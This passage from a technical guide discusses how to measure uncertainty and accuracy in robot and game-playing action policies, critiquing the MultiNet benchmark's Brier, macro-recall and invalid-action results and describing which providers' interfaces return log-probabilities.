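Other methods measure uncertainty about the network's parameters. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an action would change if the network's last layer had slightly different parameters that fit the training data about equally well. The method, CoMP, keeps the starting noise fixed, so it does not estimate how often the policy takes each action.

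BayesDiff, an earlier method than CoMP, underestimates a policy's uncertainty because it treats the uncertainty at each step of the flow as unrelated to the uncertainty at the steps before. Independent errors partly cancel, so its estimate shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, even though the policy has become no more certain. In tests on three simulated robot tasks, BayesDiff recovered only 6% to 23% of the variance that a large set of sampled networks produced. CoMP tracks how the errors are related and came within 0.2%.

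Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues describe CoMP as better calibrated. In this test, "calibrated" means close to the sampled networks, which are themselves an approximation, not that 80% confidence goes with 80% success. In a separate test on nine LIBERO tasks, the better of two CoMP versions classified 79% of runs correctly as successes or failures. That version took 1.85 seconds per decision for Pi0.5, which is too slow for most live control.

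Developers can also train a policy to output its own uncertainty. Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, trained networks to predict a variance along with each velocity, carried that variance through to the final output, and tested the method on images. Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, built a similar output into a large robot policy. They report that it helped identify inaccurate actions and, together with the policy's other signals, gave an average of 1.54 seconds' warning before failures. They caution that the variance measures the expected size of errors and does not certify safety in unfamiliar situations. Both methods add up variance over the steps much as BayesDiff does, so their estimates should also shrink as the number of steps grows. Variances from a ten-step flow and a 50-step flow are therefore not comparable.

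### A risk score is not a probability

When Rao and colleagues covered the left wrist camera of a two-armed robot, accel for the left arm rose from 0.057 to an average of 0.095, while accel for the right arm barely changed. The rise is a useful warning about the left arm, but 0.095 does not mean a 9.5% chance of failure. Doubling every accel value would leave all its rankings and alarms unchanged, whereas doubling a probability changes the forecast.

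An alarm threshold doesn't supply the missing probability either. The table shows the 10% false-alarm target applied to two of Rao and colleagues' settings, both using Pi0.5.

| | Simulated LIBERO tasks | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 3.7% | 47% |
| Failures that accel detected | 85% | 94% |
| Target rate of false alarms | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that an alarm means failure | 25% | 89% |

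The calculation in the last row assumes that the false-alarm rate met its target. The same kind of alarm means something very different in the two settings because failures were much more common on the real robot.

To turn a signal into a probability, an evaluator has to fit it to known outcomes, for example by Platt scaling, and then test the calibration on other runs. But the result is the probability that the task will fail, so it can't replace the probabilities of individual actions in a Brier score.

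### What providers' interfaces return

Closed language models present a different problem, because the probabilities exist but may be out of reach. OpenAI's developer reference includes a `top_logprobs` field, for the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Posts on the company's developer forum show that what comes back depends on the model and the settings:

- In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that a request for the 20 most likely tokens works with GPT-4.1 nano.
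- In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user writes that no OpenAI reasoning model has returned log-probabilities since o1-preview.
- *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message that models in the GPT-5 series can return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."
- In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user gets log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 after switching reasoning off. The list comes back empty, for GPT-5.2 as well, when the user also requires the reply to follow a fixed data format.

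The last point forces a choice on the evaluator, because the setting that prevents format errors also removes the probabilities.

Anthropic and Google both let developers call their models through software written for OpenAI's interface. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to doing so, lists log-probabilities as always empty. A forum reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* states that Gemini does not yet support them through this route. Neither source covers the companies' own interfaces, which may differ.

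Much of this evidence comes from users, and it covers OpenAI's models only up to GPT-5.3. Support has also changed between versions, so the evaluator should send a trial request with the exact model and settings before planning a test that relies on log-probabilities.

A list of 20 tokens is enough for Heist's nine actions if each is a single digit, but it can't cover all 36 pairs of actions in Overcooked. The probability of a missing token is unknown, but no higher than that of the last token on the list.

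If the provider returns no token probabilities, the evaluator can still sample. For a reasoning model, sampling is the better method even when probabilities are available, because the final token's probability leaves out the variation between chains of reasoning. Sampling costs more than it does for a flow-matching policy. An older version of Anthropic's guide *openai sdk* describes a limit of one reply per request, so 20 draws take 20 requests, and a maximum temperature of 1, with higher values reduced to 1. One user on the OpenAI forum suspects that the interface may silently ignore some sampling settings. The evaluator should therefore treat the draws as describing the model as its provider runs it.

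### Probabilities that the model writes out

Guruprasad and colleagues instead had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write out their probabilities. In MultiNet 1.0, GPT-5 and Magma, a model trained on both language and robot tasks, had to list 36 probabilities for Overcooked. One request gives a complete set of probabilities, so this method needs far fewer requests than sampling.

The prompt should ask the model to forecast the expert's move, because the Brier score treats the model's numbers as that forecast. The Heist prompts define each number as "the probability that this option should be selected as the next step". A model could interpret this as how likely a skilled player is to make the move, how often the model itself would make it, or how good the move is. If two routes were equally good, a model rating the moves would answer 50/50 even if the expert always took the same route.

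The two GPT models also received different prompts. To reduce invalid outputs, GPT-4.1's prompt described the task as a simulation, put key instructions in capitals and left out irrelevant details. GPT-4o's higher invalid-action rate may therefore be partly due to its prompt.

Rounding can also make outputs invalid. A model that assigns equal probability to all nine Heist actions might write 0.11 nine times, which adds up to 0.99. For 36 actions, it might write 0.03 each time, which adds up to 1.08. A program that requires a total of exactly 1 would reject both lists and give them the worst possible score, although both are reasonable ways to write a uniform guess. Rounding to two decimals can shift the total by up to 0.045 for nine actions and 0.18 for 36. An evaluator should accept lists whose totals are within those limits, rescale them to sum to 1, and report how many needed rescaling.

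It is unclear how closely such lists match the models' behaviour. MultiNet's results don't compare the stated probabilities with repeated choices. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' finding that models do not act on their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer a question. That decision differs from a choice between game moves, so the finding is a reason for doubt but isn't conclusive.

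An evaluator can check directly whether the probabilities a model lists match how often it chooses each action. For each frame in a sample, the model lists its probabilities in one request and chooses a single action in each of 20 others, all with the same image and description. If it gives "right" 58% and then moves right in 12 of the 20, the two agree. If it moves right in 19, they almost certainly don't, because a true probability of 58% would produce 19 or more only about three times in 10,000. One frame is weak evidence, so the evaluator should average the differences over many frames.

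Even with a mismatch, the stated list could still forecast the expert's move better than the model's own choices do. Its score would then measure the model as a forecaster rather than as a policy.

### Which results can share a table

Scores belong in the same column if they all measure how likely the policy is to output each action when it runs.

| Source of the probabilities | Brier MAE | Brier score | Condition for sharing a column |
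|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Yes | Yes | Same temperature as the policy uses; no reasoning before the action |
| Repeated draws | Yes, from one draw per step | Yes, from two draws, with the correction | Fresh noise or random sampling for every draw |
| A fixed action | Twice the error rate | Twice the error rate | A label stating that the policy gives no confidence |
| A stated list | Separate column | Separate column | Joins the others only if it matches repeated choices |
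| accel, CoMP and similar signals | No | No | Belong with measures of failure detection |

All rows also need the same frames and the same rule for invalid outputs. A report should give the number of draws per step for any results based on samples.

By these conditions, MultiNet's Brier chart should not show OpenVLA and Pi0 FAST, whose probabilities come from logits, beside GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which write their probabilities as text that may not describe how they act. The chart also omits Pi0 Base, although repeated sampling would have given it a score that measures the same thing as OpenVLA's.

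## Reading the measures beside accuracy

MultiNet 0.2 reported accuracy, Brier MAE and invalid-action rates from the same recorded frames, so it is a good test of what the other two measures add to accuracy. They add a lot, although some of the results support different conclusions from the ones its researchers drew.

### Five models on 16 games

Guruprasad and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, OpenVLA, Pi0 Base and Pi0 FAST on all 16 Procgen games in May 2025. They ran every model on a random 10% of the recorded expert episodes for each game. None of the models had been trained on the games. The GPT models received a prompt that listed the legal actions, while the three VLAs received a one-line description of the task.

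The VLAs also had to work with unfamiliar inputs. Their training images were 224 by 224 pixels, so the evaluators resized and padded Procgen's 64 by 64 frames. The Pi0 models, which normally receive three camera views and the state of the robot's joints, received one game image, two blank images and a row of zeros. The scores therefore depend on both the model and how it was adapted to Procgen.

Exact match rates ranged from about 1% (GPT-4o in Starpilot and Pi0 FAST in Heist) to about 27% (OpenVLA in Coinrun). The table summarises the results across games.

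| Model | Rank by exact match | Rank among valid outputs only | Brier MAE | Macro recall | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | 1 | Generally above 1.50 | 8% to 12.5% | None |
| Pi0 Base | 2 | 2 | Not reported | 6% to 10% | Relatively few |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 5 | Above 1.70 | 7% to 11% | Fewer than GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | Above 1.70 | Below 2.5% to 8.5% | Frequent |
| Pi0 FAST | 5 | 3 | Above 1.70 | 2% to 10%, mostly below 6% | Frequent |

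GPT-4o and Pi0 FAST both had trouble producing valid actions, and in some games more than 80% of outputs were invalid. Excluding the invalid outputs moves Pi0 FAST up from last place to third and GPT-4.1 down from third place to last. GPT-4o also overtakes Pi0 Base in a few games, including Coinrun and Dodgeball.

Guruprasad and colleagues take a change like this as a sign that a model would do better with fine-tuning, a better prompt or constrained outputs. This is reasonable, but the gain may be small. A model with an exact match rate of 3% and 80% invalid outputs is correct on 15% of its valid ones, which is not far above chance in a game with nine actions.

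### Micro and macro averages

A micro average gives every step equal weight. When each step has exactly one right answer, micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 (which combines the two) all equal the exact match rate, so reporting all four gives no more information than reporting one.

A macro average calculates a measure separately for each action and then weights every action equally. If the expert uses nine actions and moves right at 90% of steps, a policy that always moves right has an exact match rate of 90%. Its macro recall is only 11%, because its recall is 100% for one action and zero for the other eight.

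Guruprasad and colleagues consider macro recall the most representative of their accuracy measures. One drawback is that an action the expert took ten times counts as much as one it took 10,000 times. But macro recall is very useful for detecting a policy that ignores the screen. Such a policy outputs action $k$ equally often whatever the expert did, so its recall for that action is simply $m_k$, the share of its outputs that are action $k$. With $K$ actions and a share $v$ of invalid outputs,

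$$\text{macro recall}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k m_k=\frac{1-v}{K}$$

With nine actions and no invalid outputs, this is 11.1%, whichever actions the policy prefers.

Many of the MultiNet results are close to what a policy that ignored the screen would score. OpenVLA's macro recall was typically 9% to 12%, and GPT-4.1's was about 11% in simpler games such as Heist and Maze. Pi0 FAST's was about 2% in Heist, which is what a policy that ignored the screen would score if 82% of its outputs were invalid. These figures give little sign that the models used the screen, but they don't prove that the models ignored it, since a model could be better than chance on some actions and worse on others.

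Guruprasad and colleagues attribute the lower recall in games with "fire" actions partly to the difficulty of timing a shot. Some of the drop may also occur because these games have more actions, which lowers the recall expected by chance. MultiNet numbers its actions from 0 to 12, and in a game that used all 13, a policy that ignored the screen would have a macro recall of 7.7%. OpenVLA's lowest result, about 8%, was in Ninja, which has several directional "fire" actions.

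### Collapse onto a few actions

Each of the five models output a few actions far more often than the rest. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 40% of the expert's moves to the right but only about 1% of its moves to the left. GPT-4o also favoured moving right, reproducing 22% of the expert's moves in that direction. OpenVLA reproduced 32% of the expert's "do nothing" actions, compared with as little as 3% for actions near the ends of its range.

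OpenVLA tends to output "do nothing" because its decoder maps the middle of its output range to that action in most of the games. By coincidence, the evaluators also relabelled expert actions outside a game's list as "do nothing". Every model was right noticeably more often when it output "do nothing" than when it output another action, and Guruprasad and colleagues suspect that the relabelling is the reason.

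OpenVLA may have reached first place partly because its default action was also the evaluators' default label. Rescoring every model without the relabelled steps would show how much this helped. OpenVLA also had its highest recall on the actions the expert used most, which raises the exact match rate even if the policy's actions don't depend on the screen.

Pi0 FAST came last on exact match even though it is also a VLA, which weakens the paper's conclusion that VLAs did better because of their robust architecture.

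Some descriptions of collapse are also hard to reconcile. Guruprasad and colleagues report that both GPT models had almost no recall for "do nothing", but also suggest that the models often default to it when uncertain. They list the actions Pi0 FAST predicts most often as 1, 5, 8 and 9 in one place and as 6 and 8 in another. A table showing how often the expert and each model used each action would settle both points.

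An evaluator can use the same table to test whether a policy's accuracy depends on the screen. The test pairs each of the policy's outputs with the expert's action from a different, randomly chosen step of the same game. If $q_k$ is the share of the expert's actions that are action $k$, the expected exact match rate after this shuffling is

$$\sum_k q_k m_k$$

Suppose the expert moves right at 30% of steps and a policy moves right at 60%, and each uses the other eight actions equally often. If the policy's actions were shuffled across steps, they would still match the expert's 21.5% of the time, almost twice the 11% expected from a uniform guess. If the policy's real exact match rate is 22%, it has probably learned little beyond which action is common.

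### What the Brier results support

A high Brier MAE score means only that a model gave the expert's actions little probability. Even a uniform guess among nine actions scores 1.78. Guruprasad and colleagues interpret scores close to 2 as evidence of poor calibration, but Brier MAE doesn't measure calibration.

A score above 1.70 means the expert's action had an average probability below 15%, compared with 11% for a uniform guess. By this measure, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Pi0 FAST were at best slightly better than guessing.

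OpenVLA generally scored above 1.50, which means it gave the expert's action an average probability below 25%. A uniform guess over nine actions scores 1.78, so OpenVLA beat it in any nine-action game where it scored between 1.50 and 1.78. That would still be weak evidence of skill, because a policy that always chose the same action with complete certainty would score 1.60 if the expert took that action at 20% of steps.

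Invalid outputs also raise these scores because each one counts as 2. Readers therefore need the invalid-action rate for the same game to interpret the scores.

### Prompts and image complexity

GPT-4.1 produced fewer invalid outputs than GPT-4o, but it also had a more carefully written prompt. Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that language models improve substantially with suitable constraints. Their comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model. Running each model with each prompt would do so, and would take only four combinations per game.

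GPT-4.1's accuracy lead over GPT-4o seems to have come at least partly from following the output format more often. GPT-4.1 was ahead when invalid outputs counted as mistakes and behind when they did not. A developer choosing between the two models by exact match rate alone could have paid for the newer model when a better prompt would have been enough.

The researchers also conclude, from weak correlations, that complex images hurt the GPT models and help Pi0 FAST. Across the 16 games, the correlations between macro recall and two measures of image complexity were −0.41 and −0.35 for GPT-4o, −0.18 and −0.13 for GPT-4.1, and 0.30 and 0.34 for Pi0 FAST. With only 16 games, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation stronger than 0.50 in either direction about one time in 20. All six correlations are weaker than that, so they are not good evidence of an effect.

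### MultiNet 1.0

In December 2025, Guruprasad and colleagues tested GPT-5, Pi0 Base and Magma on a wider range of tasks, including question answering, object recognition, tool calls, robot control and the cooking game Overcooked. All three models did poorly in Overcooked, where they had to choose among 36 pairs of actions.

Pi0 mostly output pairs 25 and 26, in which one player stays still and the other moves south or east. Because these numbers are adjacent, a continuous output that barely changed from frame to frame would produce this pattern if the evaluators rounded it, as they did in version 0.2.

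The three models also produced invalid outputs for different reasons:

- Pi0's outputs on language tasks were more than 90% invalid. It often repeated the word fragment "increa".
- Magma often replied with coordinates when the task required a word or a number. Its developers had trained it to mark positions in images, and Guruprasad and colleagues think it confused the two kinds of task.
- GPT-5 usually followed the format but sometimes gave a plan or an explanation where the task required a short label. Better prompts reduced its invalid outputs.

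A single invalid-action rate would not distinguish a model that produces gibberish from one that gives a sensible answer in the wrong form.

Pi0's 90% rate needs careful interpretation because Pi0 normally can't write text. To test it on language tasks, the researchers took PaliGemma, the VLM on which Pi0 is based, and replaced most of its internal weights with Pi0's, but kept PaliGemma's original output layer. They interpret the combined model's gibberish as evidence that robot training destroyed Pi0's language ability. Another possibility is that the original output layer couldn't decode what the new weights produced. Briefly retraining only that layer would help to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the rate describes the combined model and doesn't predict how often Pi0 would send a robot an illegal command.

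The researchers took GPT-5's tool-call accuracy of 37.38% from a public leaderboard and did not run the model themselves, so they have no invalid-action rate for GPT-5 to compare with those of the other two models.

### Three diagnostics that need a baseline

MultiNet 1.0 introduces two more ways to explain low accuracy and changes how invalid robot commands count. All three can mislead without a suitable comparison.

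**Clipped accuracy** is the accuracy after moving each out-of-range action to the nearest legal one. Guruprasad and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on what a model could achieve with better formatting, but that bound is actually the exact match rate plus the invalid-action rate. Clipped accuracy can be lower because clipping may choose the wrong legal action. In Heist, for example, it turns 9 into 8 (right and up), which is still wrong if the expert moved right, while a different repair might have produced the expert's move. Clipping can also raise accuracy by luck if the expert often uses the action at the end of the range.

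In Overcooked, the researchers also score each player's action separately. They suggest that a model with high accuracy for each player and low accuracy for the pair understands the players but not how they coordinate. However, accuracy can be lower for the pair even when there is no coordination problem. If a model is right about each player 60% of the time, independently, it gets both right only 36% of the time. An evaluator should compare the accuracy for pairs with the product of the two players' accuracies before concluding that the model misunderstands coordination.

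The evaluator assigns each invalid robot command the same error as the average-action baseline described earlier, then divides the model's total error by the baseline's, so the baseline scores 1. A model that outputs only valid commands, with three times the baseline's error, would score 3. If half its outputs became invalid, its score would improve to about 2. Magma and Pi0 both had high errors on robot control, so readers need their invalid-action rates to interpret those scores.

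### How Brier MAE limits the exact match rate

Guruprasad and colleagues write that a good Brier score with a poor exact match rate indicates "well-calibrated uncertainty but indecisive predictions". *Do Multimodal Foundation Models Truly Generalize?*, the 2026 workshop version, repeats this claim in its supplement. The claim is wrong about calibration, and a good Brier score can occur with a poor exact match rate only within limits.

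Assume that the policy takes its most probable action and that both measures use the same probabilities. At a step where the policy doesn't match the expert, the expert's action has a probability of at most 50%, so the Brier MAE for that step is at least 1. A low average therefore requires many matches:

$$\text{exact match rate}\ge 1-\text{Brier MAE}$$

A Brier MAE of 0.30 guarantees an exact match rate of at least 70%. A Brier MAE of 1 or more guarantees nothing.

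A score of 1.00 would look good in Overcooked, where a uniform guess scores 1.94. A policy could score almost 1.00 without ever matching the expert if it always gave the expert's pair of actions slightly less than 50% probability and another pair slightly more. But that policy would be badly calibrated, because it would be about 50% confident in choices that were always wrong.

The same is true more generally. A calibrated policy's average confidence in its chosen action equals its exact match rate. The expert's action can't have a higher probability than the chosen one, so its average probability can't exceed the exact match rate either. For a calibrated policy, therefore,

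$$\text{Brier MAE}\ge 2\,(1-\text{exact match rate})$$

If a calibrated policy matches the expert at 20% of steps, its Brier MAE is at least 1.60. A lower score would prove that the policy is overconfident, the opposite of what Guruprasad and colleagues suggest. But a score of 1.60 or more doesn't prove that the policy is well calibrated. A policy that is always certain and has the same match rate also scores 1.60, because its Brier MAE is exactly twice its error rate, however overconfident it is.

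In MultiNet 1.0, the two measures may not use the same probabilities, because the list of prompts includes two for Overcooked. One is for a single number and goes with the exact match rate, while the Brier-type score has its own prompt for 36 probabilities. If the scores come from separate replies, the first inequality is a useful check on the model's stated probabilities. A Brier MAE of 0.30 beside an exact match rate of 50%, for example, would mean that those probabilities don't describe the model's choices.

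Nobody can run this check on the printed results. The December 2025 paper defines Brier MAE, but neither it nor the workshop supplement gives values for it. Version 0.2 has charts and the approximate figures above. Anyone submitting results to the project's code repository, Manifold Research's *MultiNet* (2024), is asked to include a file of the model's predictions for each game, with the version 0.2 files as examples. If those files include the probabilities, anyone could use them to calculate the squared Brier score and test calibration directly.

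### Newer models and a 2026 comparison

Newer models have superseded those in both versions of MultiNet. GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models when it came out in August 2025, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page now ranks it 71st of 242. On NVIDIA's leaderboard of robot policies, Pi0 FAST ranks 14th, with a success rate of 15.5%, and the newer Pi0.5 is tied for 11th, with 28.0%. The MultiNet scores are therefore useful as worked examples but provide little information about current models.

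More recent results cover whole tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a test of tool-using assistants, lists accuracy and three measures of confidence for 15 agents. Higher is better in every column. The figures are consistent with "calibration" meaning 1 minus the calibration error and "Brier" meaning 1 minus the Brier score. The table shows four of the agents.

| Accuracy | Calibration | AUROC | Brier |
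|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 68.5% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 33.2% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 12.9% | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The agent in the first row is the most accurate of the 15, but its confidence is not very informative. Its calibration and Brier figures nearly equal its accuracy, as they would if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer. Its AUROC of 0.57 means its confidence barely helps identify the one-fifth of its answers that are wrong.

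The second agent is less accurate, but its confidence is much more useful. Its Brier figure was 0.84, compared with the 0.78 it would get by always forecasting its success rate of 68.5%. This agent could be the better choice if a person can check its least confident answers, but the first agent is better if nobody checks.

Low accuracy doesn't always mean poor calibration. The agent in the third row is right only a third of the time, but it is slightly better calibrated than the most accurate one. The agent in the last row is far too confident. If it had always forecast 12.9%, its Brier figure would have been 0.89 instead of 0.49.

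Princeton's table has no column for invalid actions, so it doesn't show how often the agents made malformed tool calls. It also reports confidence in a final answer, which can't be compared with MultiNet's probabilities for single moves.

### Common patterns and what they suggest

Each pattern below suggests an explanation, which the evaluator should test before acting on it.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What to check |
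|---|---|---|
| Low exact match rate, many invalid outputs | Format or range errors may hide better choices | Separate counts for each kind of error; a run with constrained outputs |
| Low exact match rate, few invalid outputs | The policy chooses badly, so stricter formatting won't help much | Whether it beats a uniform guess |
| No invalid outputs at all | A clamp or mask may be responsible | The rate before repair |
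| Exact match rate above chance, macro recall near $1/K$ | The policy favours the expert's common actions | The exact match rate after shuffling |
| High exact match rate, Brier MAE near that of a uniform guess | The policy is underconfident | Average confidence against accuracy |
| Brier MAE below twice the error rate | The policy is overconfident | The size of the gap at each level of confidence |
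| Exact match rate below 1 minus Brier MAE | The two scores come from different outputs, or there is a mistake | Which replies each score used |
| High accuracy, AUROC near 0.5 | Confidence won't help to find the errors | Other warning signs, such as disagreement between repeated runs |

### What a report must state

Readers can apply these checks only if the evaluator publishes enough detail. A report should state:

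- the exact version of each model, the full prompt and any changes to the model's inputs or outputs;
- the number of games, episodes and steps in the test, and how the evaluator labelled expert actions outside the legal list;
- the invalid-action rate before and after repair, with a separate count for each kind of error;
- the exact match rate over all outputs and over valid outputs, with the share of each action in the expert's and the policy's outputs;
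- where the probabilities came from, with the sampling settings, random seeds and number of draws;
- the Brier score for each game as a number, the penalty for invalid outputs and the score of a uniform guess;
- average confidence beside accuracy, with uncertainty ranges calculated by resampling whole episodes.

The evaluator should also publish the raw output and the probabilities for every step, so that others can recalculate the scores under different rules.
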